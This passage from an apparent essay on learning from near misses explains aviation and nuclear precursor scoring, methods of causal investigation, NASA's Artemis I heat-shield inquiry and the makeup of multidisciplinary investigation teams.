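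The reports are not a random sample either. The waiver gives pilots a stronger reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed a violation than when nobody could have noticed. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference entry, adds that many airlines now monitor flight data automatically and encourage crews to explain any alert in writing, which may change what crews send to NASA. The entry warns that people have often treated the ASRS database as statistically valid when it is not.

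A count of reports can still set a minimum. If NASA holds 100 truthful reports of separate events, at least 100 such events occurred. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need the number of unreported events and the number of flights. The radar data from Washington came closer to providing a rate, because radar records an encounter whether or not anyone reports it.

### Scoring an event by what could have happened

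Analysts use traditional risk matrices to rate an event's severity and likelihood. For a near miss, it is unclear which outcome they should rate. If an airliner lands with faulty brakes and bursts a few tyres, an analyst might rate the burst tyres, a slow slide off the runway or a crash that kills everyone.

Event Risk Classification, which an airline working group called ARMS devised in the late 2000s, replaces them with two more specific questions. The first is how severe the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated into one, to paraphrase *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The second is how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. The analyst considers only those barriers, not how often such events happen.

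In the ARMS version, an event that could credibly have led to a catastrophic accident scores 50 if the remaining barriers were effective, 102 if their effectiveness was limited, 500 if it was minimal and 2,500 if only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. Scores are lower when the potential accident is less severe, down to 1 for an event that could not have become an accident.

On 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it. Four airliners full of passengers were waiting there. The pilots saw lights ahead and asked the controller whether the runway was clear, and he said it was. They flew over the first airliner, began to climb away, and came within about 60 feet of the ground over the second.

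The answer to the first question is a collision between full airliners, which is catastrophic. For the second, the analyst counts only the barriers that had not already failed. The crew had misread the lights and had not set up the instrument guidance that would have shown the error, and the controller's check had not caught it. The only remaining barrier was the chance that the pilots would recognise the mistake in the last few seconds. Every airline pilot practises climbing away, so "minimal" seems right, for a score of 500. An analyst who thought the recognition was mostly luck would choose 2,500. Either way, the event gets top priority, although nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

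FAA reviewers would have sorted the Washington near misses differently if they had asked the same questions, but they were mostly looking for broken rules. When a helicopter and an airliner came close at night, the credible accident was again catastrophic, and the main remaining barrier was often one pilot's ability to pick out the right set of lights.

The scores depend on judgement. In its guidance on the method, ICAO (2024) replaces the usual estimate of probability with an assessment of the remaining barriers. ICAO acknowledges in its presentation that this is still somewhat subjective, and suggests that analysts can reduce the problem by learning which barriers typical scenarios contain. It also proposes adding up the scores to show how much risk an airline has taken. I would be more careful about that step, because it treats fifty well-defended events as equal to one in which only luck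 prevented an accident, and the scores are too rough to justify that.

### The nuclear method

The NRC uses a calculation instead of the judgement about barriers. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the agency analyse precursors using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures will lead to an accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

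The method uses an event tree, which starts with a trigger, such as a loss of power, and splits at each safety function according to whether it works or fails. Each path ends in either a safe state or core damage. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in core damage.

Suppose that a trigger leads to harm only if three independent barriers all fail, and that they fail with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1.

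| What had failed | Calculation | Chance of harm after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet known | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| The first barrier | 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| The first two barriers | 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the first two barriers failed and the third held, the event scores 0.1, which is 5,000 times the usual figure. The analyst treats the two failures as certain but leaves the third barrier at its usual failure rate, even though it worked. This rule is a formal defence against outcome bias, since treating the third barrier's success as certain would give every near miss a score of zero. The NRC's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events*, applies the rule both to equipment that worked and to equipment that wasn't needed during the event.

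When there was a trigger, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what did fail. Many weaknesses are found without a trigger, for instance when a pump fails a routine test. The analyst then calculates how much the weakness raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In the toy example, suppose the first two barriers were out of action for a tenth of a year and the trigger occurs about once every ten years. The chance of a trigger in that period was about 0.01, and the chance of harm was 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Subtracting the usual risk over the same period makes almost no difference because that risk is so small.

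Often nobody knows when a part stopped working. If the evidence suggests that a pump broke at the end of its last successful test, the analyst counts all the time since then. If it could have broken at any point since, they count half that time. They then usually add the repair time and, in most cases, cap the total at a year.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets three thresholds:

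- **A precursor** has a score of at least 1 in a million.
- **An important precursor** has a score of at least 1 in 10,000.
- **A significant precursor** has a score of at least 1 in 1,000.

The lowest threshold can be higher for events with a trigger, because some fairly ordinary shutdowns at a given plant would otherwise qualify. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so analysts left it off the list.

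The September 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse is on the list of significant precursors, with a score of about 1 in 1,000. The scoring programme did not exist before the Three Mile Island accident, so the score could not have warned anyone there. Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times, most recently for a problem its staff found in 2002.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, an inspection at Davis-Besse found leaks around nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had opened a cavity in the steel around one nozzle, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The company concluded that that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

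Later that year the plant found two more problems. After a large leak, pumps have to draw spilled coolant from a pit in the floor called the sump and send it back to the reactor. Loose debris and unsuitable paint inside the building could have blocked the sump's screen. Debris that got through would have damaged the high-pressure pumps because of a flaw in their original design.

The reactor had not suffered a trigger, so the analysts estimated how much these weaknesses together had raised the risk over one year. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives these inputs:

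| Size of leak | Usual chance in a year | Chance with the damaged lid | Chance of sump failure in such a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 |

The most important path to core damage was a large leak followed by a blocked sump. The analysts estimated a 0.8 chance that the pumps could not keep running with the sump blocked. This path contributes about 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0048, which is most of the final score of 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.

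The two faults were more dangerous together than they appeared separately. With leaks at their usual frequency, the best estimate of the risk from the sump problem was a few in a million. But the damaged lid made a large leak about 6,000 times more likely, and a large leak would have required the sump to work. Reason's theory predicts this kind of combination, and here the analysts could quantify it. The precursor programme looks for such overlaps. The NRC's main inspection process generally scores each of a plant's failings on its own, so it would miss an overlap between two problems with unrelated causes.

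The figure of 6 in 1,000 is uncertain because the estimated chances of a leak depend partly on experts' judgement of how fast the cavity had grown, and the sump was even harder to model. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from a few in 1,000 to several in 100. That whole range is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the event deserved to be taken just as seriously despite the uncertainty. The analysis was a poor way to raise an alarm, though, because the NRC finished it almost three years after the discovery.

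### When barriers share a cause

The toy example assumed that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that each barrier has the same overall failure rate as before, but a single cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure, disables all three once in 1,000 triggers. The chance of harm after a trigger rises from 0.00002 to about 0.001, roughly 50 times as high. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal this increase.

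If the first two barriers fail together, the shared cause is the more likely explanation, because two independent failures would coincide only once in 5,000 triggers. After such a double failure, the chance that the third barrier will also fail is about 0.87 instead of 0.1.

In several of the NRC's significant precursors, a single cause affected more than one piece of safety equipment. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked from a water-treatment unit into a storage tank and clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps. Two of the pumps ran on electric motors and the third on steam, so a power cut would not have stopped all three, but they all drew water from the same tank. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both of the breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor jammed in the same way, and an operator had to shut it down by hand.

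At least one barrier holds in a real near miss, but this doesn't prove that no shared cause was at work. It would in the toy example, because the shared cause there always disables all three barriers. A bad maintenance procedure, however, usually makes failures more likely but not certain, so a pump it has damaged may pass today's test and fail next month. Under the NRC's handbook, analysts therefore can't set the chance of a shared failure to zero just because the other pumps passed their tests.

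The handbook also tells analysts to define the shared cause broadly. If one pump cracked because the plant had neglected a known problem, the analyst has to treat the neglect as the cause, even if inspectors find no cracks in the other pumps. This rule probably overstates the danger at some plants. But the models can also understate it, because they do not cover similar parts in different systems, such as breakers of the same type.

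### What the programme has found

The NRC has an advantage over ASRS because the law requires American nuclear plants to report specified failures. Sattison, who worked at the Idaho national laboratory that screens the reports, calls compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. However, plants usually don't have to report the failure of one of several parallel sets of equipment.

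According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. Inspectors found a tenth for which no plant had filed such a report. How long a failure lasts can matter as much as the failure itself. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve while the parallel equipment was out for maintenance, which left both sets of low-pressure cooling pumps unavailable. The valve was reopened four minutes later, and the event did not qualify as a precursor.

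At least six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesel generators or the equipment that supports them. Over three years, the programme counted 16 precursors from failed generators, matching its previous record from 1990 to 1992. This is probably the most useful kind of result, because it shows plants and inspectors which equipment to check.

The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the lowest total for any ten-year period. Hunter found no statistically significant increase and takes this as a sign that the plants are managing risk effectively. That is reasonable, but the evidence is limited, because with about seven precursors a year a real increase could easily go undetected. Two losses of outside power account for about 65 per cent of the total risk from all 74 events, so a single event can outweigh several years of improvement. Sattison warns against using the programme's reports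 to identify trends over longer periods, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its screening criteria and its models.

An event tree also covers only the accidents that someone has thought of. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to assess or had too little information about. By 1997 there were no such unassessed events, partly because the models had improved. Sattison suggests treating a noteworthy event that does not fit the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate. That seems wise, since the 1977 leak at Davis-Besse did not fit what the manufacturer believed about leaks.

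The method needs a detailed model of each plant and failure rates for its parts. AI development is a young industry without such records, but it could ask the two questions of Event Risk Classification long before it could calculate anything like a core damage probability.

### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Studying near misses prevents accidents only if the two have similar causes. The common-cause hypothesis is that they do. This is different from the idea of a shared cause that disables several barriers at once. The hypothesis goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

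Later critics, notably the safety engineer Fred Manuele, pointed out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are lost. The ratio is also weak evidence that preventing minor incidents would prevent serious ones. A factory could have 300 harmless stumbles on the stairs and one gas explosion, which would fit the ratio well, but better handrails would not prevent another explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Wright concluded in a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), that researchers on both sides had confused the frequency and severity of events with their causes, and had never properly tested the hypothesis.

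Wright then tested the hypothesis on British railways. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one railway company. In their 2004 journal article, they sorted causes into 21 types and compared how often each appeared in events that led to injury or death, events that led only to damage, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three types, which they considered qualified support for the hypothesis.

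If the study used the customary 5 per cent threshold and the tests were independent, three or more differences would turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if the causes were identical. So the three differences are not strong evidence against the hypothesis. But the lack of a difference in the other 18 types is weaker support for it than it seems, because a study with few accidents can miss real differences, and broad categories of cause can make unlike events look alike. The records also come from one company, so the result may not hold in other industries.

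Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains that had passed a red signal on Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This is a favourable case for the common cause hypothesis, because whether the error leads to a collision depends largely on whether another train is in the way. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, state the hypothesis more loosely, as the idea that similar networks of influences may lie behind both kinds of event. That version is more plausible for complicated accidents but harder to refute.

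The railway studies therefore support learning from near misses that could have become the accident in question, but they give little support to the idea that any reduction in small mishaps will prevent disasters. To use an event tree or answer the first question of Event Risk Classification, an analyst has to name the accident and the path to it. If nobody can find such a path, analysts may have little to learn about serious accidents from a harmless event, or they may not yet understand the system well enough to see the path.

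## Tracing an anomaly to its latent causes

A score can show that an event deserves an investigation, but not why it happened. Investigators in most industries look for the causes in roughly the same order.

Expert teams start by preserving evidence, because it disappears quickly. After an Air Canada airliner flew over a taxiway at San Francisco, the airline used the plane again before senior managers knew how serious the event had been. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so it had recorded over the approach before anyone tried to retrieve the audio.

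Next, investigators build a timeline, mainly from records made at the time, and list the explanations that could fit it. Listing several guards against confirmation bias, the habit of looking mostly for evidence that supports a favoured explanation. They then look for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations, and try to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. Once they know what physically happened, they ask which design and management decisions allowed it. If they get the physical cause wrong, they will probably blame the wrong decisions too.

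### Four methods applied to one event

Suppose a nurse on the night shift sets a pump to give a patient a painkiller at 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0. The pump has an alarm for high doses, but the ward manager has switched it off. The hospital's rules require a second nurse to check the setting, but the night shift has only one nurse. Four minutes later, a doctor who happens to walk past notices the number and stops the pump. The patient is unharmed.

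Investigators using **five whys**, a method from Toyota's factories, ask why a problem happened and then ask why again of each answer. Here, the drug ran too fast because the nurse entered 50. The nurse entered 50 because the decimal-point key did not register, and the key did not register because it was worn. Nobody had replaced it because nobody checks the keypads, which the maintenance schedule leaves out. The hospital adds keypads to the schedule, which is cheap and sensible. But a team that had started by asking why no alarm sounded would have found different causes. Because each question gets only one answer, each team would miss what the other found.

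**A fault tree** starts from the outcome to avoid and works backwards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Fault Tree Closure Summary* (2003), written after the loss of a second space shuttle, describes such trees as covering "every conceivable sequence of events that could cause a system to fail". A fatal overdose, for example, requires someone to enter the wrong rate, the alarm and the second check to miss it, and everyone else to fail to notice in time. Under "wrong rate" in the tree, the analyst lists possible causes, such as a worn key, a misread prescription or a software fault, and rules them out one by one.

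The tree can also be used to calculate how often errors go uncaught. Suppose nurses enter a wrong rate once in 1,000 infusions, the alarm misses one such error in 50, and a second nurse misses one in 10. If these failures are independent, an error gets past both checks in two infusions per million. Without the alarm and the second nurse, that rises to one in 1,000, which is 500 times as often. However, the tree does not show why a sensible manager would switch off an alarm, and it has no branch for a cause that nobody thought of.

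**AcciMap**, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges causes by level, from government and regulators at the top, through management, down to staff and equipment. Arrows show which causes influenced which. In this case, the hospital's board had frozen hiring. The freeze left only one nurse on the night shift and left the pharmacy without the technician who kept the pump's list of safe doses up to date. The outdated list set off false alarms all night, so the manager switched the alarm off. The hiring freeze had therefore removed two barriers that the calculation treated as independent. AcciMap's weakness is that each arrow depends on somebody's judgement, so a determined investigator can link a budget to almost any mishap. The map also does not show how strong each influence was.

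**CAST** (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Nancy Leveson's method. The analyst diagrams who is supposed to control what and what information each of them receives, then asks why each person's decision made sense to them at the time. The ward manager switched off the alarm because the nurses had begun to ignore every alarm on the ward, including those for real emergencies. The head of pharmacy did not know that the list was causing trouble, because nurses reported the false alarms to the equipment department, which tested the pumps and found they worked as designed. The hospital can fix this by sending the alarm records to the pharmacy, even if the hiring freeze continues. However, CAST requires many interviews, and people may remember their reasons as clearer than they were. It also gives no probabilities, so it doesn't help much in deciding which of a dozen flaws to fix first.

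A fault tree is most useful while investigators are still looking for the physical cause. AcciMap and CAST are better for finding the management conditions behind it, and five whys is probably best kept for small problems with one obvious chain of causes.

### The damage to Artemis I

In December 2022, NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Blocks of Avcoat covered its heat shield. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes Avcoat as a resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. When heated, the resin breaks down, forming a layer of char and releasing gases that carry away much of the heat.

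Chunks of char had broken off the capsule's heat shield in more than 100 places, when the char should have worn away evenly, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. But the auditors warned that a repeat could lead to the loss of a crew. They found no sign that debris had hit the capsule, but there was enough of it, in large enough pieces, that it could have made a parachute fail. The damage was an anomaly, and on the auditors' view of the debris it was also a near miss.

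The investigators had good evidence. NASA had fitted the shield with pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers at different depths, which helped show when the pieces came off. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the shield and used scans to look inside it. Some evidence was missing because NASA had not recovered all the hardware that Orion jettisoned on the way down.

The return path was an obvious place to look. Orion had made a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. This allows a wider choice of landing sites. NASA had simulated a skip entry on the ground before the flight, but says those tests did not reveal the problem.

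### Competing explanations and 121 tests

The investigation included a fault tree, with help from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of specialists who advise the agency's programmes. NASA eventually settled on trapped gas as the explanation. Between the two dips, the heating eased and char formed more slowly, but the heat already stored in the Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

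Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, thinks NASA's explanation is too simple. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argues that engineers need to explain how cracks grow across a curved structure 16.5 feet wide that also has to withstand vibration and air pressure. He suggests that moisture could have cracked the blocks while the capsule stood on the launch pad. He also cites a chart showing that about 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large chunks broke away during the first dip, before the lull in heating that NASA blamed.

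The explanations are partly compatible. None of the experts Wattles interviewed for the CNN report *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, including Camarda, disputed that low permeability and trapped gas had damaged the shield. The disagreement was about whether NASA understood the process well enough to predict what would happen on the next flight.

NASA's engineers ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. Many of the tests used an arc jet, which blows electrically heated gas over a sample. Others used lasers, with X-ray images taken as the sample heated. Separate wind-tunnel campaigns tested how air flowed over a damaged shield.

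By May 2024, engineers trying to reproduce the failure had made Avcoat shed char, but not quite as it had in flight, and senior officials admitted that they might never find a definitive cause. NASA upgraded its arc jets for the investigation, according to AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024). The Avcoat cracked when engineers used the upgraded equipment to match the milder heating that the sensors had recorded.

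This also explained why the earlier tests had missed the problem. They had used much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. At those rates, permeable char formed quickly and let the gas escape, so this failure was less likely than in flight. AI developers can often reproduce behaviour more directly by resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in its record.

The shield itself held the most useful clue. About 6 per cent of its surface happened to be permeable, and none of that area had cracked. If 103 damaged places (the count that Marín gives) had been scattered at random, the chance that all of them would miss the permeable area is

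0.94^103 ≈ 0.0017, or about 1 in 600.

That figure overstates the evidence, because damage can spread and the permeable patches might have been in a part of the shield with gentler heating. To address the second problem, NASA made a test block that was half permeable and half impermeable and heated both halves together. The comparison supported the trapped-gas explanation.

### The decisions behind the heat shield

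Trapped gas explains the cracks, but not why NASA flew a shield that trapped gas. The Apollo capsules of the 1960s and 1970s also used Avcoat, but workers injected it by hand into a honeycomb. For Orion, this method meant filling 300,000 cells one at a time. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, switched to just under 200 ready-made blocks, which Space.com columnist Leonard David reports took a quarter of the time.

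The change also had a structural reason. When workers made a honeycomb shield for a 2014 test flight, cracks appeared along its seams and the material was weaker than expected. NASA considered it only marginally acceptable for that flight. A CAST analyst would therefore find that the decision made sense at the time. Camarda argues, however, that the Apollo engineers chose honeycomb because they knew solid blocks would crack, and that they understood why permeability mattered.

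The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* quotes Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, describing some of these conditions as "little links in the error chain" when the agency announced its findings in December 2024. He named changes to the recipe for Avcoat, changes to the shape of the blocks, and a gradual loss since Apollo of knowledge about how to make the material.

One of the links illustrates a latent failure. Before Artemis I flew, the manufacturer had already built the Artemis II shield with no permeable areas. Nobody yet knew that permeability protected the shield, and making the material more uniform had removed the only parts that would have survived undamaged.

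There may also have been an earlier warning. Camarda says the report of NASA's independent reviewers contains a picture of Avcoat cracking and shedding pieces in a 2019 arc-jet test. He recalls that when he raised it at a meeting in January 2026, Kshatriya replied that hindsight is 20/20. An unexplained crack in a heat shield is serious enough to justify a few more tests, even if its importance is clearer in hindsight, and these tests might have exposed the problem three years before the flight.

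### The independent review and the decision to fly

In spring 2024, NASA asked a separate team, chaired by Paul Hill, to check the investigation. Hill had led the flight directors when the shuttle returned to service after the *Columbia* disaster. He told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but they "had a better story" than he anticipated. After three months, his team agreed with NASA about the technical cause.

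Agreement from a reviewer who started out sceptical is some evidence that the engineers were right. But Camarda says the reviewers had no money for their own tests or analysis, and NASA redacted almost all of their report before publishing it. If so, the reviewers could catch mistakes in the engineers' reasoning but could not produce data that might contradict it, and outsiders cannot see which explanations the team ruled out or why.

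Kshatriya said that NASA could change either the material or the environment it flew through. Later missions would use more permeable blocks, but Artemis II already had its shield attached, and replacing it could have delayed the flight by a year or more. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the return path. The capsule would rise much less between dips, and it would travel at most 1,775 nautical miles from entering the atmosphere to the end of the heating. This ruled out about half of each launch window.

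The decision depended partly on a computer model called the Crack Indication Tool. Camarda objected that it could not predict how cracks would grow. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, agreed that it couldn't, but was reassured because its results matched laboratory tests and the conditions that had caused cracking on Artemis I. This is weaker support than it sounds, because engineers already knew what had happened in both cases, and a model can be tuned to fit known results. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, did not think the crew was in danger but called the risk moderate.

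### What the Artemis II flight showed

Artemis II returned its four astronauts unharmed on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

The safe return alone proves very little, because by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Camarda had told CNN beforehand that the crew would probably come home safely. He was more afraid that a safe flight would convince managers they had made the decision well.

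The condition of the shield is much better evidence because it shows how close the material came to failing. Material came off in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA estimates that cracking and material loss fell by about 90 per cent. Camarda had predicted that a new path would do little, because so many chunks had come off during the first dip. If the new path had prevented only the later losses, roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the damage should have remained, but only about 10 per cent did.

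Other features of the flight support NASA's explanation. The new shield had no permeable areas, so better material cannot account for the improvement. According to Marín, the new path was meant to cut the time at high temperature by only about a third, from 20 minutes to 13. If damage had been proportional to that time, there would have been about 67 damaged places. The much larger fall in damage fits the idea that the material cracks only when gas pressure reaches a certain level.

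The result shows that NASA understood enough to prevent most of the damage, which was what it needed for this decision. But the comparison covers only two flights, and the new path also changed the heating during the whole descent, so the result does not show that the lull between dips was the main problem.

### Where to stop asking why

The Artemis I investigation could have stopped at any of several causes, each pointing to a different remedy.

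| Question | Answer | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the char break off? | Trapped gas cracked it | Fly a path that prevents the build-up |
| Why could the gas not escape? | Most of the Avcoat was not permeable | Make permeable blocks |
| Why did the tests before the flight not show this? | They used too much heat | Test the whole range of heating expected in flight |
| Why did the engineers not know that permeability mattered? | Knowledge had faded since Apollo | Record why a design works as well as how to build it |
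| Why did NASA give up the Apollo method? | It was slow, and the 2014 shield had cracked during manufacture | Treat the block version as a new design, with no credit for Apollo's record |

An investigator could go on to ask why NASA needed to build shields faster, and eventually reach the federal budget. Nothing about the heat shield itself determines where the questions should stop. Rasmussen observed that investigators usually stop when they run out of evidence, or when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. Those reasons are practical, but they bias the results, so a company that is good at running training courses will tend to conclude that its staff need training.

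The choice of method also biases the results. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident-investigation manuals in 2009 and found that each contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which kinds of factor matter. They called the consequence "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". In the pump example, five whys led to a keypad and CAST led to a missing flow of information, although the event was the same. Lundberg and his colleagues studied what manuals tell people to do, and experienced investigators may not follow them. Still, the form that people have to fill in probably has some effect on what they look for.

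A reasonable rule is to trace each line of causes back to something that somebody has the power to change, and then ask why once more, in case the same condition has weakened something else. A second method with different assumptions also helps, at least for events serious enough to justify the time.

### The dispute over "root cause"

Some safety researchers would drop the term "root cause". Like Reason, the physician Richard Cook held that no single fault is enough to cause a serious accident. He argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that calling one fault the root cause misunderstands how the system failed, and he thought people do it because they want something specific to blame. The term can also do harm if an organisation fixes the one root cause it identified, ends the investigation and leaves the other faults in place.

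The usual reply is that a cause is worth finding if changing it would have prevented the event, even if it is not the only cause or the deepest one. In its rules for investigating mishaps, NASA defines a root cause in roughly this way, as a factor whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and notes that there is typically more than one. The philosopher James Woodward has defended a similar view of causation in general, in which causes are the things we could change to change the result.

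On this view, the damage on Artemis I had at least two root causes, the impermeable blocks and the return path, and changing either should have prevented most of it. NASA tested the claim about the return path by flying Artemis II. The claims about lost knowledge and poor choice of tests may well be true, but they have not passed the same kind of test and are harder to check, because nobody can repeat the 2010s with better records.

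The reply seems right about the word, but Cook's objection is still a good guide to what goes wrong in practice. The definition is also vague, because "prevent recurrence" doesn't specify what must not recur. Permeable blocks should prevent another cracked heat shield of this kind. But the launch of Artemis I also damaged 60 electrical cabinets on the launch tower, and NASA OIG's account of that damage is very similar. Engineers had concentrated their sound tests on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20, relying on old shuttle data for the low range. Officials said that vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz had opened the cabinet doors and let in corrosive exhaust.

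In both cases, the tests had left out the conditions that caused the damage. NASA planned to strap the cabinet doors shut, which should protect the cabinets. An investigator who traced the damage only as far as the doors, or the permeability of Avcoat, would have had no reason to check which conditions other tests had left out.

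## Which specialists belong on an investigation team

NASA's heat-shield tests and launch-tower tests both left out the conditions that later caused damage, but different specialists ran them. A heat-shield engineer has little reason to know how anyone tested an electrical cabinet. This is the basic argument for putting people from several fields on an investigation. Specialists in each field work with their own kind of evidence, and there are causes they usually suspect and causes they tend to overlook.

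### Six views of one fire

*Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) describes how a petrochemical plant investigated a fire that cost $16 million in repairs and lost production. The fire began in a charge heater, a large gas-fired unit that helps turn waste from oil refining into usable products. One of the heater's steel tubes overheated and tore. An instrument on the tube was supposed to detect overheating, but no alarm sounded.

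Six specialists might approach the fire like this:

| Specialist | First question | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | How were crews really running the burners that week? | Habits that everyone on the shift considers normal |
| Maintenance engineer | What has changed since the tubes were last cleaned? | Work that the records show as done but that did not succeed |
| Designer | What firing pattern did we assume when we placed the instrument? | Ways of running the heater that the design never considered |
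| Human-factors researcher | What could the operators see, and why did it look safe? | The physics of the tube |
| Statistician | How often has this heater, or one like it, run this way without a fire? | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Outsider | How do you know the cleaning works? | Which odd-looking practices have a good reason behind them |

The plant drew its investigators from operators, maintenance staff, engineers and supervisors, and added people from other sites, including an experienced facilitator. The team found that operators had been firing the burners unevenly to get more heat without setting off the alarms. The maintenance department had adopted a new way of removing coke, a residue that builds up inside the tubes, and nobody had checked whether it worked. The leftover coke acted as insulation, so the steel got hotter. Together, the two changes moved the hottest part of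 the tube to a point above the instrument, which was still at the height the designers had specified.

It takes all of these facts to explain why the alarm stayed silent, and different departments knew different ones. The operators knew about the burners but not the coke, and the maintenance staff had no reason to think about where the instrument was. In interviews, every team member said a varied team was valuable because colleagues saw the same problem so differently.

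The team also did some of a statistician's work, though it may not have included a statistician. They compared the heater with similar ones that had not caught fire, and with the same heater on uneventful days. They labelled each link in their explanation as a fact, an inference or a guess.

### The arithmetic of blind spots

Suppose four investigators each have a 0.4 chance of spotting a particular cause. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

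1 − 0.6^4 ≈ 0.87.

If they have identical blind spots, they all spot it or all miss it, so adding the other three people leaves the chance at 0.4.

A team of specialists can find more causes than a team whose members miss causes independently of one another, because one specialist's weak area is another's strong one. If the cause is equally likely to lie in operations, maintenance, design or human factors, and each investigator spots 85 per cent of the causes in their own field and 25 per cent in each of the others, each still spots 40 per cent on average.

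| Team of four | Chance of finding the cause |
|---|---|
| Identical blind spots | 40% |
| All from one field, with independent misses within each type of cause | 76% |
| Generalists, each with a 40% chance on every cause | 87% |
| One from each field | 94% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, but the order does not, as long as the average stays the same and people are better in their own field than outside it.

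The calculation assumes that one person spotting the cause is enough. In the heater fire, the team had to combine several facts, so leaving out one department could have made it impossible to find the full explanation. Even a complete team can fail if its members don't share what each of them alone knows.

A team with a wider range of specialists will also propose more wrong explanations. If each investigator has a 10 per cent chance of proposing a plausible but false explanation, four independent investigators will propose at least one in about 34 per cent of cases. The wider range helps the team generate explanations, but the team still needs tests to choose between them.

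### The NTSB's groups and parties

The NTSB gets much of its expertise by borrowing specialists from other organizations. It has a staff of about 400 and handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 other transport accidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

After a major accident, it sends a "go-team" led by an investigator in charge. NTSB (2024) explains that specialists on the go-team chair separate groups, chosen to suit the accident. For an air crash, these can include:

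- **Operations and human performance**, which cover how the crew flew and why they acted as they did.
- **Structures, systems and powerplants**, which cover the airframe, its equipment and its engines.
- **Air traffic control, weather and aircraft performance**, which cover the conditions of the flight and how the aircraft moved.
- **Maintenance records and flight recorders**, which supply much of the history.
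- **Survival factors**, which covers why people lived or died.

The specialists on an investigation team depend on the type of accident. For a highway crash, they include a highway engineer and an expert on the mechanics of trucks or buses.

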